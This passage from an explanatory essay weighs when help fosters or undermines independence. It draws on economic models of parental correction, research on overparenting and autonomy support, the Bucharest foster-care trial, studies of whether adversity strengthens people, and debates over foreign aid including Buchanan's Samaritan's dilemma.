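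In *The cognitive science of caregiving*, Max Kleiman-Weiner, one of the model's designers, describes a second model, which centres on this later period. The caregiver and learner first interact, and then the learner acts alone. The caregiver tries to make the learner do as well as possible in the second phase, so it can be better to let the learner face manageable risks than to help with whatever the learner wants now.

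People seem to reason partly in this way. *Preparing a learner for an independent future* (Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that participants preferred improving a learner's knowledge to getting a task done efficiently, but only when the knowledge would be useful later. This fits Ellerman's exception for vaccination, where the child doesn't need to learn anything.

An older economic model shows how help can slow learning even if it never discourages the child. *Parental Guidance and Supervised Learning* (Lizzeri and Siniscalchi, 2006) describes a child who repeats a task and learns from mistakes, and a parent who knows the right action and can soften the consequences of those mistakes. The loss from a mistake is the square of its size. Suppose the right action is 10 and the child tries 4, leaving aside random variation. Without help, the mistake is 6, the loss is 36, and the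 child gets evidence that the right action is 10. If the parent makes up half the difference, the loss falls to 9, but the child gets evidence that the right action is 7. If the parent makes up the whole difference, the child loses nothing and has no reason to change a guess that is still wrong by 6.

The best policy in this model is to correct part of the child's mistake. The child may learn more slowly than without a parent, but suffers much less harm from mistakes. How much to correct depends on how fast the child learns and how much the parent cares about the distant future. A slow learner gains little from each mistake, so a parent who mainly cares about the next few years should correct more. But a slow learner also needs more practice to get rid of the error before the parent is gone, which is a reason to correct less if the parent gives enough weight to the child's later life.

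The parent in the two economists' model cannot teach by explaining or demonstrating. In the main version, the child also doesn't notice the parent's help. This separates the effect of lost practice from any effect of the child taking help as a sign that they are incapable, but Leonard's four- and five-year-olds could see who had finished the puzzle.

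## Controlling, protective and autonomy-supportive parents

Researchers usually study how parenting affects children by asking families how the parents behave and how the children are doing, then looking for a correlation. They can't assign children to overbearing parents for ten years, as Leonard could assign them to a single takeover by a stranger. Many start from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of what people need to be motivated and well.

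### Acting willingly

The theory proposes three basic psychological needs. Zhang and Ji (2023), in *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, describe autonomy as the need to direct one's own experiences and actions, competence as the need to feel effective, and relatedness as the need to feel connected to other people. According to the theory, people need all three to thrive, so a child who gives up autonomy to win a controlling parent's approval will still suffer for it.

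Autonomy here means acting willingly, not doing without help. A girl who asks her father to read her essay because she wants it to be good is acting autonomously, though she depends on him. A boy who does his homework alone because his father won't speak to him otherwise is independent but not autonomous. Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, point out that people can even defer autonomously to an authority they trust. Autonomy in this sense is close to what Ellerman means by the word, and different from self-reliance.

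Parents support autonomy when they take the child's view seriously, give reasons for their demands and offer choices. In *How-to parenting program*, Mageau, Joussemet and colleagues (2022) distinguish autonomy support from warmth and from structure, which means consistent rules and expectations. Structure is the opposite of permissiveness, not of autonomy support, so a parent can be strict about homework and still support a child's autonomy.

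Psychological control means pressuring a child to behave, think or feel a certain way through threats, guilt or the withdrawal of love. Overprotective parents usually have better intentions. Flamant (2022) lists several forms of overprotection, including treating children as younger than they are, invading their privacy, constantly warning them of danger and intervening in their problems without good reason. The table shows how parents of each kind might treat a ten-year-old boy who would rather play than do his fractions.

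| Kind of parenting | What the parent does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy support | Agrees that it's annoying to stop a game, explains why fractions are useful, and lets him choose which exercise to do first |
| Structure | Keeps to a rule that homework comes before screens |
| Warmth | Takes an interest in him whatever marks he gets |
| Psychological control | Tells him he is a disappointment and stays cold until he finishes |
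| Overprotection | Fears that a bad mark will upset him, and does the hardest sums |
| Permissiveness | Lets him skip homework whenever he likes |

One parent can do the first three things in the same evening. Overprotective and permissive parents both spare the boy some effort, but the permissive parent leaves him to face his teacher the next day. Permissiveness is far milder than the neglect of children in Bucharest's orphanages.

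### How strong the links are

Bradshaw and colleagues, who include one of the theory's founders, combined 238 studies with more than 126,000 participants. In the 46 studies that measured both, parents' autonomy support correlated with children's well-being (life satisfaction, vitality and good mood) at r = 0.30. The correlation r is 0 when two things have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. In 171 studies, parents' psychological control correlated with children's depression, anxiety and other negative feelings at r = 0.26. Both links weakened slightly but remained when the researchers accounted for the other kind of parenting. This suggests that supporting a child's autonomy involves more than refraining from control.

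Suppose we split children into two equal groups by how much their parents support their autonomy. With r = 0.30, and if both measures follow bell curves, about 60% of the group with more support will have above-average well-being, compared with about 40% of the other group. With no correlation, both figures would be 50%. Differences in autonomy support statistically account for 9% of the variation in well-being, so many children are unhappy despite having supportive parents, or doing fine despite having unsupportive ones.

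Research on intrusive parenting gives slightly smaller figures. *Intrusive Parenting and Adolescent Internalizing and Externalizing Symptoms* (Ryan, Zimmer-Gembeck and colleagues, 2026) combined 231 studies of people aged 13 to 25, counting psychological control, overprotection, helicopter parenting and a lack of autonomy support as intrusive. Intrusive parenting correlated at 0.24 with internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, and at 0.22 with externalizing symptoms, such as aggression and delinquency. But results differed far more between studies than chance would explain. The analysis accounted for little of this variation, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular group of families.

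Part of the variation comes from combining help with coercion. Psychological control had a stronger link with internalizing symptoms than helicopter parenting did. Helicopter parents, also called overparenting parents, hover nearby to solve their children's problems, often with good intentions. Zhang and Ji combined 52 studies of overparenting with 20,357 participants, most of them around 20 years old, and found correlations of only 0.15 with depression and 0.14 with anxiety. With a correlation of 0.15, the 60% and 40% in the earlier example become 55% and 45%.

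*A Systematic Review of "Helicopter Parenting"* (Vigdal and Brønnick, 2022) found a similar contrast. Helicopter parenting was directly linked with anxiety in 5 of 10 studies, and controlling parenting in 11 of 12. Counting studies this way is crude, because a small study can easily miss a weak link. Still, the evidence against controlling parents is stronger than the evidence against parents who help too much.

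### Mood and self-reliance

Most of this research measures how young people feel rather than how well they can look after themselves. A 2024 meta-analysis by McCoy and colleagues comes closer to measuring self-reliance. It combined 111 results from 53 studies of young adults, according to Likelier's *Parenting in Overdrive*. Those with helicopter parents tended to have less confidence in their abilities, manage their emotions and behaviour less well, adjust less well to their studies, and have more internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and depression. These associations were small to moderate.

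Helpful overparenting may affect mood and self-reliance differently. For *Adolescent Reports of Demanding and Responsive Features in Helicopter and Overprotective Parenting* (2026), Zimmer-Gembeck, Ryan and colleagues surveyed 512 Australians aged 16 to 19. They separated "demanding" overparenting, which includes invading privacy and trying to make all the major decisions, from "responsive" overparenting, which includes stepping in to save the child from difficulty. The two often occur together, so the researchers examined each while holding the other constant.

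Demanding overparenting was associated with more distress, less confidence in coping and more avoidance of decisions. Responsive overparenting had no clear link with distress, and adolescents who reported more of it felt more supported. But they also relied more on others when making decisions (r = 0.18).

This resembles Ellerman's distinction between overriding people's direction and undercutting their reason to act. If the pattern is causal, people may be content with kind help that makes them more dependent, and surveys of their happiness would not reveal the problem. But the link with dependence is weak, and asking others for advice can be sensible. The survey was also done only once, so indecisive adolescents may have prompted their parents to do more.

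### Independence and culture

Psychologists have disagreed about whether autonomy matters in every culture. In 1991, Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that people in collectivist cultures don't need it, because they value duty and deference to authority more. Supporters of self-determination theory reply that a person can do a duty willingly, so a daughter who looks after her grandmother because she believes in doing so is as autonomous as one who moves abroad.

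Pinquart and Nguyen (2026), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support*, examined the disagreement using 404 studies of more than 266,000 young people in 53 countries. Those whose parents supported their autonomy tended to have fewer internalizing problems (r = −0.18) and externalizing problems (r = −0.13). Differences between countries accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the results for internalizing problems, and differences between world regions added nothing. Whether a country was individualist or collectivist made no clear difference.

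The two psychologists also distinguished parents who encourage willing action from those who encourage independence. With homework, the first kind might help a boy find his own reason to learn fractions, while the second might urge him to work through the problems without asking anyone. Encouraging willing action was more strongly linked to both kinds of problem.

| What parents encourage | Correlation with internalizing problems | Correlation with externalizing problems |
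|---|---|---|
| Willing action | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Independence | −0.13 | −0.07 |

Culture mattered only for encouraging independence, which had a weaker link with internalizing problems in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. Pinquart and Nguyen suggest that children there may take this encouragement as a lack of regard from their parents. An earlier study found that letting adolescents make independent choices was linked to better outcomes in the United States but not in Ghana.

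Encouraging willing action is hard to distinguish from encouraging independence, because parents who do the first usually do the second too. Pinquart and Nguyen could classify only about 60% of the studies. In the least individualist countries, nearly 85% of the results concerned willing action, so researchers had rarely tested independence where critics would most expect it to fail. Over 40% of the studies came from the United States and China, and more than 140 countries had none. The evidence that willing action matters in many cultures is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matters in all of them.

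The comparison gives helpers reason to doubt that stepping back is enough. Young people whose parents pushed them to manage alone did only slightly better than others. The difference was larger for those whose parents supported them in acting for their own reasons, which can involve a lot of help.

### Do parents cause the difference?

About three-quarters of the studies that Bradshaw and colleagues combined measured parents and children only once. They can't show which came first.

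These correlations may not even reflect how the parents behaved. A depressed teenager may judge her parents harshly, which would create a correlation even if her parents behaved no differently from others. Pinquart and Nguyen found that the link with internalizing problems was stronger by about 0.1 when one person reported on both the parenting and the problems. That is a large difference, since the average correlation is 0.18. In Bradshaw's meta-analysis, the link between psychological control and ill-being was not statistically significant when outsiders, such as teachers or trained observers, rated the parents. But outsiders also miss much of what happens at home, and Pinquart and Nguyen argue that children's reports are less biased than parents' by the wish to look good.

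Children in difficulty may also attract more help. Zhang and Ji cite a 2022 study in which young adults' distress predicted later overparenting.

Following families over time can help show whether overprotection comes before children's problems or after them. *When Too Much Help is of No Help* (2023), a Dutch study, followed 2,229 children from about age 11 to about 16. Those who described their parents as more overprotective at 11 had more internalizing problems and antisocial behaviour at that age, but these problems did not increase relative to other children's over the next five years. Their internalizing problems even decreased relative to the others', though this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how many problems each child had at the start. This counts against lasting harm, but the study measured overprotection only through the children's reports at 11, and some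 parents may have started or stopped hovering after that.

*Examining bidirectional associations between overprotective parenting and adolescent problem behaviors* (2026), a Flemish study, suggests the opposite. It used data on 588 adolescents, collected twice, two years apart. The adolescents, both parents and teachers reported on the adolescents' problems. Earlier studies had disagreed about who influences whom, possibly because researchers made different choices, such as whether to ask the adolescent or the parent. The researchers therefore ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under many reasonable combinations of such choices to see whether the result depends on them.

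On average, problem behaviour increased more in adolescents whose parents were more overprotective. The evidence for this was stronger than the evidence that problem behaviour led to more overprotection. This makes it less likely that overprotective parents are only responding to a child's problems, but something else could still cause both the overprotection and the later problems.

Shared genes could explain some of the correlation. An anxious father may hover over his daughter because he is anxious, and she may become anxious because she inherited some of the same genes. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* (Jami, Hammerschlag and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies designed to separate these influences. For example, adoptive parents raise a child without passing on their genes, so a link between their behaviour and the child's problems can't come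 from shared genes. The review found that some parenting behaviours were still linked with children's internalizing and externalizing problems after researchers accounted for genes. Genes are therefore unlikely to explain everything, but this finding doesn't show how much of the correlation with overprotection is causal.

Twin studies give a reason to expect parenting to have small effects. If parents' general approach made children anxious, children raised in the same home should be more alike in anxiety than their genes would predict. According to *How important are parents in the development of child anxiety and depression*, twin studies generally don't find this extra similarity for anxiety. They find it more often for depression, but it fades as children grow up.

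Parents may still affect their children by treating them differently from each other. In *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health*, ratings of mothers' negativity towards one identical twin at age 10 correlated at only 0.31 with ratings of their negativity towards the other. The twins' depression symptoms at 12 correlated at only 0.28. Genes can't explain these differences, though measurement error explains some of them. The study was about warmth and negativity, but comparing identical twins whose parents protect them to different degrees would be a good test of overprotection.

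### Teaching parents to support autonomy

A randomized trial avoids the problems of genes and reverse causation. Mageau and colleagues ran such a trial with 293 parents at 15 primary schools in Montreal. About half took a seven-week course based on the book *How to Talk so Kids Will Listen & Listen so Kids Will Talk*. The others joined a waiting list and could take the course 14 months later.

The course teaches parents 30 skills. For example, a parent who finds boots in the hallway learns to point them out instead of attacking the child's character. When a child struggles to pour milk, the parent acknowledges that pouring is tricky and mentions that a wide glass sometimes helps. This resembles the second level of Wood's contingency rule, since the child gets a suggestion but still does the pouring.

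Parents who took the course reported supporting their children's autonomy more, and the difference lasted for a year, but their children noticed little change. Only children aged 8 or over filled in questionnaires, so the researchers may have missed a real improvement. Parents may also have changed less than they thought.

Joussemet, Mageau and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Impact of the How-to Parenting Program on Child Mental Health* that, after the course, children whose parents had taken it had fewer conduct problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking, than those whose parents were waiting to take it (d = −0.21). The difference was still statistically significant six months later but not after a year. In the course group, 29 of the 147 children improved by more than measurement error would explain, according to the researchers' test, compared with 21 of the 146 in the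 waiting group.

The course had no advantage for anxiety and low mood, which fell by similar amounts in the course and waiting-list groups. An earlier study by the same researchers had found large improvements in both after the course, but it had no comparison group. That result could be misleading, because many children on the waiting list improved without the course.

Even the gain in conduct may not be entirely real. Parents rated their own children and knew whether they had taken the course, and after seven evenings of work they may have wanted to see progress. But 20 parents on the waiting list said they had read some of the book, which could have hidden part of the benefit. Excluding these parents raised the effect to 0.33, but this comparison is less reliable because parents were not randomly assigned to read the book. The families were also unusual. Only about 4% of those invited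 took part, and 74% of the parents had a university degree.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from autonomy support, since the course teaches warmth and structure too. If Pinquart and Nguyen's correlation of −0.18 between encouraging willing action and externalizing problems were entirely causal, raising this encouragement by one standard deviation (the typical spread between parents) would reduce children's problems by 0.18 standard deviations. The reduction in the trial was 0.21. Unless the course changed parents a great deal, some of this probably came from the other skills or from raters hoping to see improvement.

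Joussemet and colleagues measured children's problems but not what the children could do for themselves. A child may fight less with his parents because they listen to him, without getting better at managing alone. To test self-reliance, a trial would need to give children tasks to do without their parents, as Leonard did with her box, and repeat the tasks months after the course.

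## Children left without care in Bucharest orphanages

One trial measured how well young people could look after themselves about 16 years after it began, but they had received far too little help as children rather than too much.

Around 2000, Romania had tens of thousands of abandoned children, many of them in large state institutions. Staff there fed and sheltered them, but each adult looked after many children, who often had to eat, sleep and use the toilet at set times. American RadioWorks' *Romania's Orphan Story 1966-2006* reports that when the neuroscientist Charles Nelson visited a Bucharest orphanage in 1999, the children came over in a group, all dressed the same. Many were cross-eyed, and he wondered whether this was because they had had too little to look at as babies in their cribs.

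### The Bucharest trial

*Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson et al., 2007) describes the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which Nelson and his colleagues set up. It is the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. The researchers screened 187 children under 31 months old in the city's six institutions for young abandoned children, and excluded 51 with medical problems such as genetic syndromes. They assigned the other 136 by drawing numbers from a hat, half to foster families and half to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. Random assignment avoided a problem with earlier studies, which had compared adopted children with those left behind even though families may have chosen the healthier children.

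The researchers also followed 72 children who lived with their own parents in Bucharest. This group shows how typical Romanian children develop, but its members were not randomly assigned. They also weighed about 570 grams more at birth, on average, than the other children in the study, so living in an institution may not explain the whole gap between them.

Bucharest had almost no foster care, so the team created its own. It recruited 56 families and paid the foster parents a salary. It also sent social workers, who visited weekly at first and helped the parents form a close relationship with the child. Ordinary foster care with less support might help children less.

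### The ethical debate

The obvious objection is that the researchers left 68 small children in places they had good reason to think harmful. Many ethicists allow a randomized trial only under clinical equipoise, when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. The team argued that this condition held because earlier studies were few and small, and Romanian officials disagreed about foster care. But the team acknowledged that those studies had all favoured foster care and that American specialists already believed in it, so the uncertainty was mostly among officials.

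The team's better argument was its policy of non-interference. Romanian authorities could move any child in the trial to a family at any time, and by the age of four and a half only 20 of the 68 usual-care children still lived in an institution. The only restriction was that no child in the foster group could go back to an institution. The trial therefore probably left no child worse off than if the researchers had never come. They could still have done more for the usual-care group if they had enough money and families to place all 136 children, but it is unclear whether they did.

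The trial may also have helped children outside it. In *Anguish of the Abandoned Child*, Nelson, Fox and Zeanah recall that the Romanian official who invited them wanted evidence to make a convincing case for reform. Several years after the study began, Romania banned placing children under two in institutions unless they were severely disabled, though it is uncertain how much the trial contributed to the ban.

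### What foster care changed

The table gives average cognitive scores, on scales where 100 is roughly average for a child's age. The scores at age 18 come from *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022).

| Age | Care as usual | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3½ | 77.1 | 85.7 | 103.4 |
| 4½ | 73.3 | 81.0 | 109.3 |
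| 18 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |

The researchers used a different test at each age, so the falling scores don't show that the children lost ability. The foster group's advantage stayed at about eight or nine points, which is unusual because gains from early programmes often fade. But at age 18 the foster group was still 21 points behind the never-institutionalized group.

These comparisons keep every child in the group they were randomly assigned to, wherever they later lived. By 18, all but 13 of the usual-care children had moved to families, so the nine points mostly measure the benefit of reaching a well-supported family earlier rather than later. The benefit compared with never leaving an institution is probably larger.

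*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combined 7,088 observations of children from the age of 30 months to 18 years. Foster care had its largest effect on reactive attachment disorder, in which a child rarely turns to a caregiver for comfort, reducing symptoms by 0.61 standard deviations. It also reduced indiscriminate friendliness with strangers (by 0.35) and anxiety and low mood (by 0.22). It had no clear effect on attention problems or aggression.

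The foster group, who had received more help from adults, also became more self-reliant than the usual-care group. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that at nearly 19, the usual-care group had the practical skills of a typical 12½-year-old, and the foster group those of a 15-year-old. These skills included self-care, communication and getting on with other people. Both groups were well behind the young people who had never lived in an institution.

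The most recent follow-up is less favourable to foster care. Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, found that at about 22, people assigned to foster care had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the usual-care group. Mens and colleagues suggest that rapid catch-up growth after early deprivation may explain these differences. Blood pressure did not differ between the groups.

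### Whether there is a deadline

Children who entered foster care younger did better. At three and a half, those placed before 18 months averaged 94.4, those placed between 18 and 24 months averaged 89.0, and those placed later averaged about 80. This could indicate a sensitive period, a stage of development when experience has unusually strong and lasting effects.

However, children placed earlier had also spent less time in an institution and more in a family. Nelson and his co-authors tried to separate the effect of age at placement from that of time in foster care by comparing children placed before and after 18 months, when both groups had been with their foster families for about a year and a half. The earlier group scored 89.6 and the later group 83.1, but with only 14 children in the earlier group, chance could explain the difference. They concluded only that earlier placement is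 better and did not set a definite cut-off age. Age at placement accounted for about 6% of the variation in the foster group's scores at age 18.

Brain recordings at first suggested a similar effect, but later analysis did not clearly support it. Vanderwert, Marshall and colleagues (2010), in *Timing of Intervention*, found that foster care increased alpha power, a measure of electrical brain activity, at age eight, mainly in children placed before 24 months. The 2023 analysis, which combined several ages and measured alpha power relative to other activity, found no overall effect.

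*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (2025) reports that Romanian children adopted in Britain were largely unaffected if they had spent less than six months in institutions, but had markedly worse outcomes if they had spent longer. This suggests a threshold in how long deprivation lasts. The Bucharest trial can't test this threshold because its youngest foster child was already nearly seven months old at placement. Delaying placement is harmful whether the cause is the child's age or the duration of deprivation.

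### Why neglect doesn't teach independence

A baby can learn that crying works if someone responds. In an institution where adults feed everyone on a schedule and respond to few individual cries, a child has less chance to learn that his actions make a difference. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* (2018), another study of the Bucharest children, links early deprivation to difficulty learning which things go together.

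*Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* (2020) points out that later skills also depend on earlier ones. A child who has rarely been spoken to will struggle to follow instructions, and therefore to learn from them. Leaving him to solve problems alone gives him little useful practice. Leonard's preschoolers, who gave up sooner after an adult took over their puzzle, already had the language and trust in adults that make such practice possible.

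Humphreys and colleagues found signs that the relationship with a caregiver mattered most. The quality of early care statistically accounted for 49% of foster care's effect on IQ at 18, and secure attachment for 71%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. The researchers also didn't randomly assign attachment, and better food or schools could have helped too.

### The claim that hardship strengthens people

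The psychologist Richard Dienstbier proposed that stress toughens people if it is limited and they have time to recover. In his view, constant stress and complete protection from stress both leave people less able to cope.

Seery, Holman and Silver, in *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010), tested this idea on a national sample of 2,398 American adults. They asked how often each person had experienced each of 37 kinds of bad event, such as a parent's death, an assault or a serious illness. They then measured well-being up to three times over the next two years.

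On average, people who had been through more were worse off. But a curve fitted the data better than a straight line. For distress, the curve was

distress = a − 0.227x + 0.101x²,

where a is the distress of someone with no adversity and x is lifetime adversity in standard deviations, on a scale that compresses high counts. Distress is lowest where x = 0.227 / (2 × 0.101), or about 1.12. At that point it is 0.227² / (4 × 0.101), or about 0.13 standard deviations, below a. The table gives the same calculation for all four outcomes, with "high" adversity meaning more than about 87% of the sample had experienced.

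| Outcome | How much worse than the best point with no adversity | How much worse with high adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty with work and social life | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Post-traumatic stress symptoms | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.28 |

In the raw averages, people with two to four events tended to do best. People with some earlier adversity also seemed to cope better with new trouble. Each standard deviation of recent bad events predicted 0.27 standard deviations more distress among people with no earlier adversity, 0.12 among those with a lot of it, and about 0.03 at the lowest point of the curve.

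The left side of the curve, where adversity seems to help, is less certain than the right. Only 194 people reported no adversity. Their average age was 44, a surprising age to reach without a single bereavement or serious illness in the family. Some may have forgotten events or not bothered to report them. As a group, they rated themselves less conscientious than people with two to four events, and careless answers can look like distress on questions where most people report few symptoms. The curve remained when the researchers adjusted for personality, but a ten-question personality test may not capture careless answering. When the researchers used the original distress scores, the improvement from no adversity to some was no longer statistically significant.

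People who report hardship are also a selected group. The survey included only people well enough to answer, so it missed those whom a disaster had killed or left in hospital. Seery and colleagues showed that people who left the study had been no unhappier than those who stayed, but that comparison leaves out people who never joined. Bereavement, which made up about 40% of the events, involves a different kind of selection. Someone who has lost two close relatives had close relatives to begin with, and the support those relatives gave may be what helps. The researchers found no sign that people without adversity were more isolated, but they checked this mainly through marriage, living alone and personality.

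### Later tests of the curve

Seery's later laboratory work supported the curve. According to *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* (2018), people who had experienced moderate adversity found holding a hand in cold water less painful and had less of a physical threat response to a stressful test. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)* (2023), a review meant to help rescued apes, judged the evidence stronger for a U-shaped curve than for a straight line, but it relied heavily on Seery's own studies.

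Other researchers have had mixed results. *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* (2018) found no benefit from moderate adversity, although it cites a study by Höltge and colleagues that found a curve for early-life adversity. In *Introducing two types of psychological resilience* (2021), anxiety and depression rose with the number of stressful events (r = 0.33) and life satisfaction fell (r = −0.31), and allowing for a curve made almost no difference. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* (2026) also links more adversity to worse well-being, but Seery found that overall trend too. The studies measured adversity differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. It is well supported that a lot of adversity does harm, but still uncertain whether a little is beneficial.

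### Means and someone to turn to

If some hardship does strengthen people, it may do so only when they have the means to deal with it, such as skill, food or money, and someone who will step in if they fail. The Bucharest children had few skills and often nobody to turn to, which could explain why the orphanages did not strengthen them.

The trial gives strong evidence that placing children with a family improves their later abilities. It can't show whether material resources or a reliable adult mattered more, because a foster family supplied both. Other research suggests that relationships matter. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* (2019) links neglect to greater sensitivity to later stress, rather than toughness, and associates a richer social environment with protection from that effect. In *Strengths-based resilience* (2026), parenting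 and personal relationships helped distinguish people who did well after childhood adversity from those who did not. These findings are correlations, and people who cope well may also find it easier to keep friends.

There is some experimental evidence, though it comes from animals. Seery and colleagues describe infant monkeys that could control the delivery of their food and water, and were later less fearful and explored more than monkeys without that control. In other experiments, young monkeys exposed to occasional stress coped better with new stress than monkeys that had not been exposed.

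Hardship may build ability when a person has both means and support, and damage it when the person has neither, but this is an inference from separate studies. Seery's survey counted events and did not record whether people had the means to cope or anyone to help them. Even if the inference is right, it gives a helper little reason to let serious harm happen. The events on Seery's list include assaults and the deaths of parents, and the apparent benefit of having lived through a few was less than a third of a standard deviation.

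## Aid to governments and the taxes they raise

Governments can come to depend on help too. In 2022 the main group of donors gave at least 200 billion dollars in foreign aid, according to *Aid effectiveness and donor motives* (Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg, 2024). Some of this money pays for clinics and schools that a government would otherwise have to fund from taxes. Economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether such aid makes poor countries more or less able to fund themselves.

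The argument now matters most for a fairly small group of countries. Aid exceeded 10% of national income in 55 countries in the 1990s but in only 22 in 2021, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. In low-income countries, aid and other official finance still equalled 62% of spending on buildings, machines and other fixed capital in 2021. Aid was worth less than 0.25% of income in middle-income countries.

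### The dependency debate

The economist Peter Bauer was one of the earliest critics of aid. He argued that a country with good conditions for growth, such as secure property and freedom to trade, can save or borrow the capital it needs, and that a country without them will not grow however much aid it gets. He also argued that because aid goes to governments, it makes control of the state more valuable, so able people compete for office instead of starting businesses.

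Jeffrey Sachs, the American economist who directed the United Nations Millennium Project, thinks this overlooks the poorest countries. In *The End of Poverty* (2005) he describes families who spend everything they have on staying alive. They can't save, and they pay almost no tax, so their government can't build the roads and clinics that would help them earn more. Private lenders won't fund a malaria clinic, since it earns nothing. Sachs argues that the "big push" the Millennium Project called for would get such countries out of this trap, so aid now should increase tax revenue later.

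William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, objects mainly to how donors work. In *The White Man's Burden* (2006), he argues that large plans like Sachs's fail because nobody is accountable for the results. Poor people can't vote an aid agency out or switch to another. He would keep aid but have agencies try small projects and take responsibility for whether each one works.

In *Dead Aid* (2009), the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo argues that aid to African governments feeds corruption and frees rulers from having to please taxpayers. She suggests telling these governments that the money will stop for good in five years, though she exempts emergency relief and charities. The economist Angus Deaton makes the argument about taxpayers more carefully in *The Great Escape* (2013). He argues that a government that gets most of its money from abroad doesn't need its people's consent to raise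 revenue, so it has less reason to serve them. Deaton accepts that health aid has saved many lives, but thinks the damage aid does to the relationship between a government and its people can outweigh such benefits.

These writers are making several different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Critics who stress it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is wasted | Bauer, Easterly | Countries grow no faster when they get more aid |
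| Aid lowers a government's effort | Moyo | Governments collect less tax because they get aid |
| Aid weakens the link between rulers and taxpayers | Moyo, Deaton | People become less willing to pay tax, or governments answer to them less |

Aid can create dependence even when it works well. For example, a foreign-funded clinic might save lives while the health ministry stops budgeting for one. Aid can also be wasted without making anyone dependent, as when a donor builds a road that nobody uses.

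The evidence that aid is wasted is mixed. Dreher and colleagues reviewed the research on aid and growth and report that most credible studies find a small positive effect or no reliable effect. But donors give some aid for other reasons, such as buying political concessions from recipients, and they find that aid can achieve this. Counting this aid makes aid meant for development look less effective than it is. Growth is also a poor measure of whether a vaccination programme works. The Center for Global Development says that health aid plausibly saves millions of lives a year, and that even many critics of aid support health aid.

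Bauer's complaint that aid often misses the poor has some support. Dreher and colleagues cite a study of 17 African countries, which found that aid from the World Bank and the African Development Bank went disproportionately to richer regions. World Bank staff told the researcher that aid works better in poorer or more remote places, but projects there are harder to carry out.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

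In a 1975 essay, the American economist James Buchanan gave a well-known theoretical basis for the claim that aid lowers effort. He called the problem the Samaritan's dilemma, after the biblical traveller who stops to help an injured stranger. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's table of outcomes. The first number in each cell is the helper's ranking of that outcome and the second is the recipient's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

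| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper helps** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Helper does not help** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the helper is a donor deciding whether to pay for clinics, and the recipient is a government deciding how hard to work at collecting taxes. The donor prefers helping to refusing whether the government collects more (4 versus 2) or less (3 versus 1), so it will help either way.

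The government can predict that the money will come either way, so it collects less tax (4) rather than more (3). The donor gets its second-best outcome, though it would have had its best if the government had collected more.

The donor might threaten to pay only if the government collects more. If the government believed this, it would collect more, because that would give it 3 instead of 1. But if it collects less anyway, the donor gets 3 from helping and 1 from refusing, so the donor will help. The government can foresee this, so the threat doesn't work.

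If the donor could make a binding commitment not to help a government that had not tried to collect taxes, the government would collect more and the donor would get its best outcome. In the model, the donor would never have to refuse help.

The game supports a commitment to conditional aid, but not ending aid. A donor that committed to never helping would also get more effort, since a government without aid prefers collecting more tax (2) to collecting less (1). But both sides would then get their third-best outcome, which is worse for each than unconditional help.

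In Buchanan's dilemma, the recipient gets its best outcome when the helper gives in, so the dilemma doesn't show that aid harms the recipient either. Buchanan was worried about the helper. According to a ProMarket essay on what he meant, the dilemma arises only because the helper minds that the recipient isn't making an effort. A donor that only wanted sick people to get treatment would have no dilemma. To conclude that the recipient is worse off, one has to add a harm that the table leaves out, such as the tax office losing practice at collecting taxes.

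### Why donors find it hard to refuse

Buchanan thought that helpers needed "strategic courage", a willingness to bear the pain of refusing help now to get more effort from recipients later. He thought people in rich modern societies had become too soft for this.

How much patience a donor would need can be illustrated by treating the rankings as amounts, which Buchanan's table does not require. Suppose the government has collected little and the donor refuses to pay. The donor gets 1 instead of 3 that year, a loss of 2. Suppose also that this single refusal persuades the government to collect more in every later year, so the donor gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1 a year. If the donor values each year at d times the year before, the later gains are worth

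d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d),

which is more than 2 only if d is above 2/3. A patient donor would come out ahead, but a minister who expects to leave office in two years would at best break even.

The government may also doubt that the donor would refuse again, since a second refusal would be just as painful. Schmidtchen, in *To Help or not to Help*, calls this dilemma time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best one when it has to be carried out. He concludes that punishing the recipient in repeated rounds does not solve the problem, and that the helper has to hand the decision to someone else. For example, a parliament that can't bear to refuse might give the decision to an agency with strict rules.

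Delegation solves Buchanan's problem only if the agent loses nothing by refusing aid, but aid agencies often have reasons to be less strict than the parliaments that fund them. *Aid, Incentives, and Sustainability*, a report by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues for the Swedish aid agency Sida, points out that government agencies, including Sida, are under pressure to spend their budgets within the year. This favours large projects that let staff "move the money" quickly. An official who has to spend the budget by December will find it hard to withhold money from a government that has missed a target.

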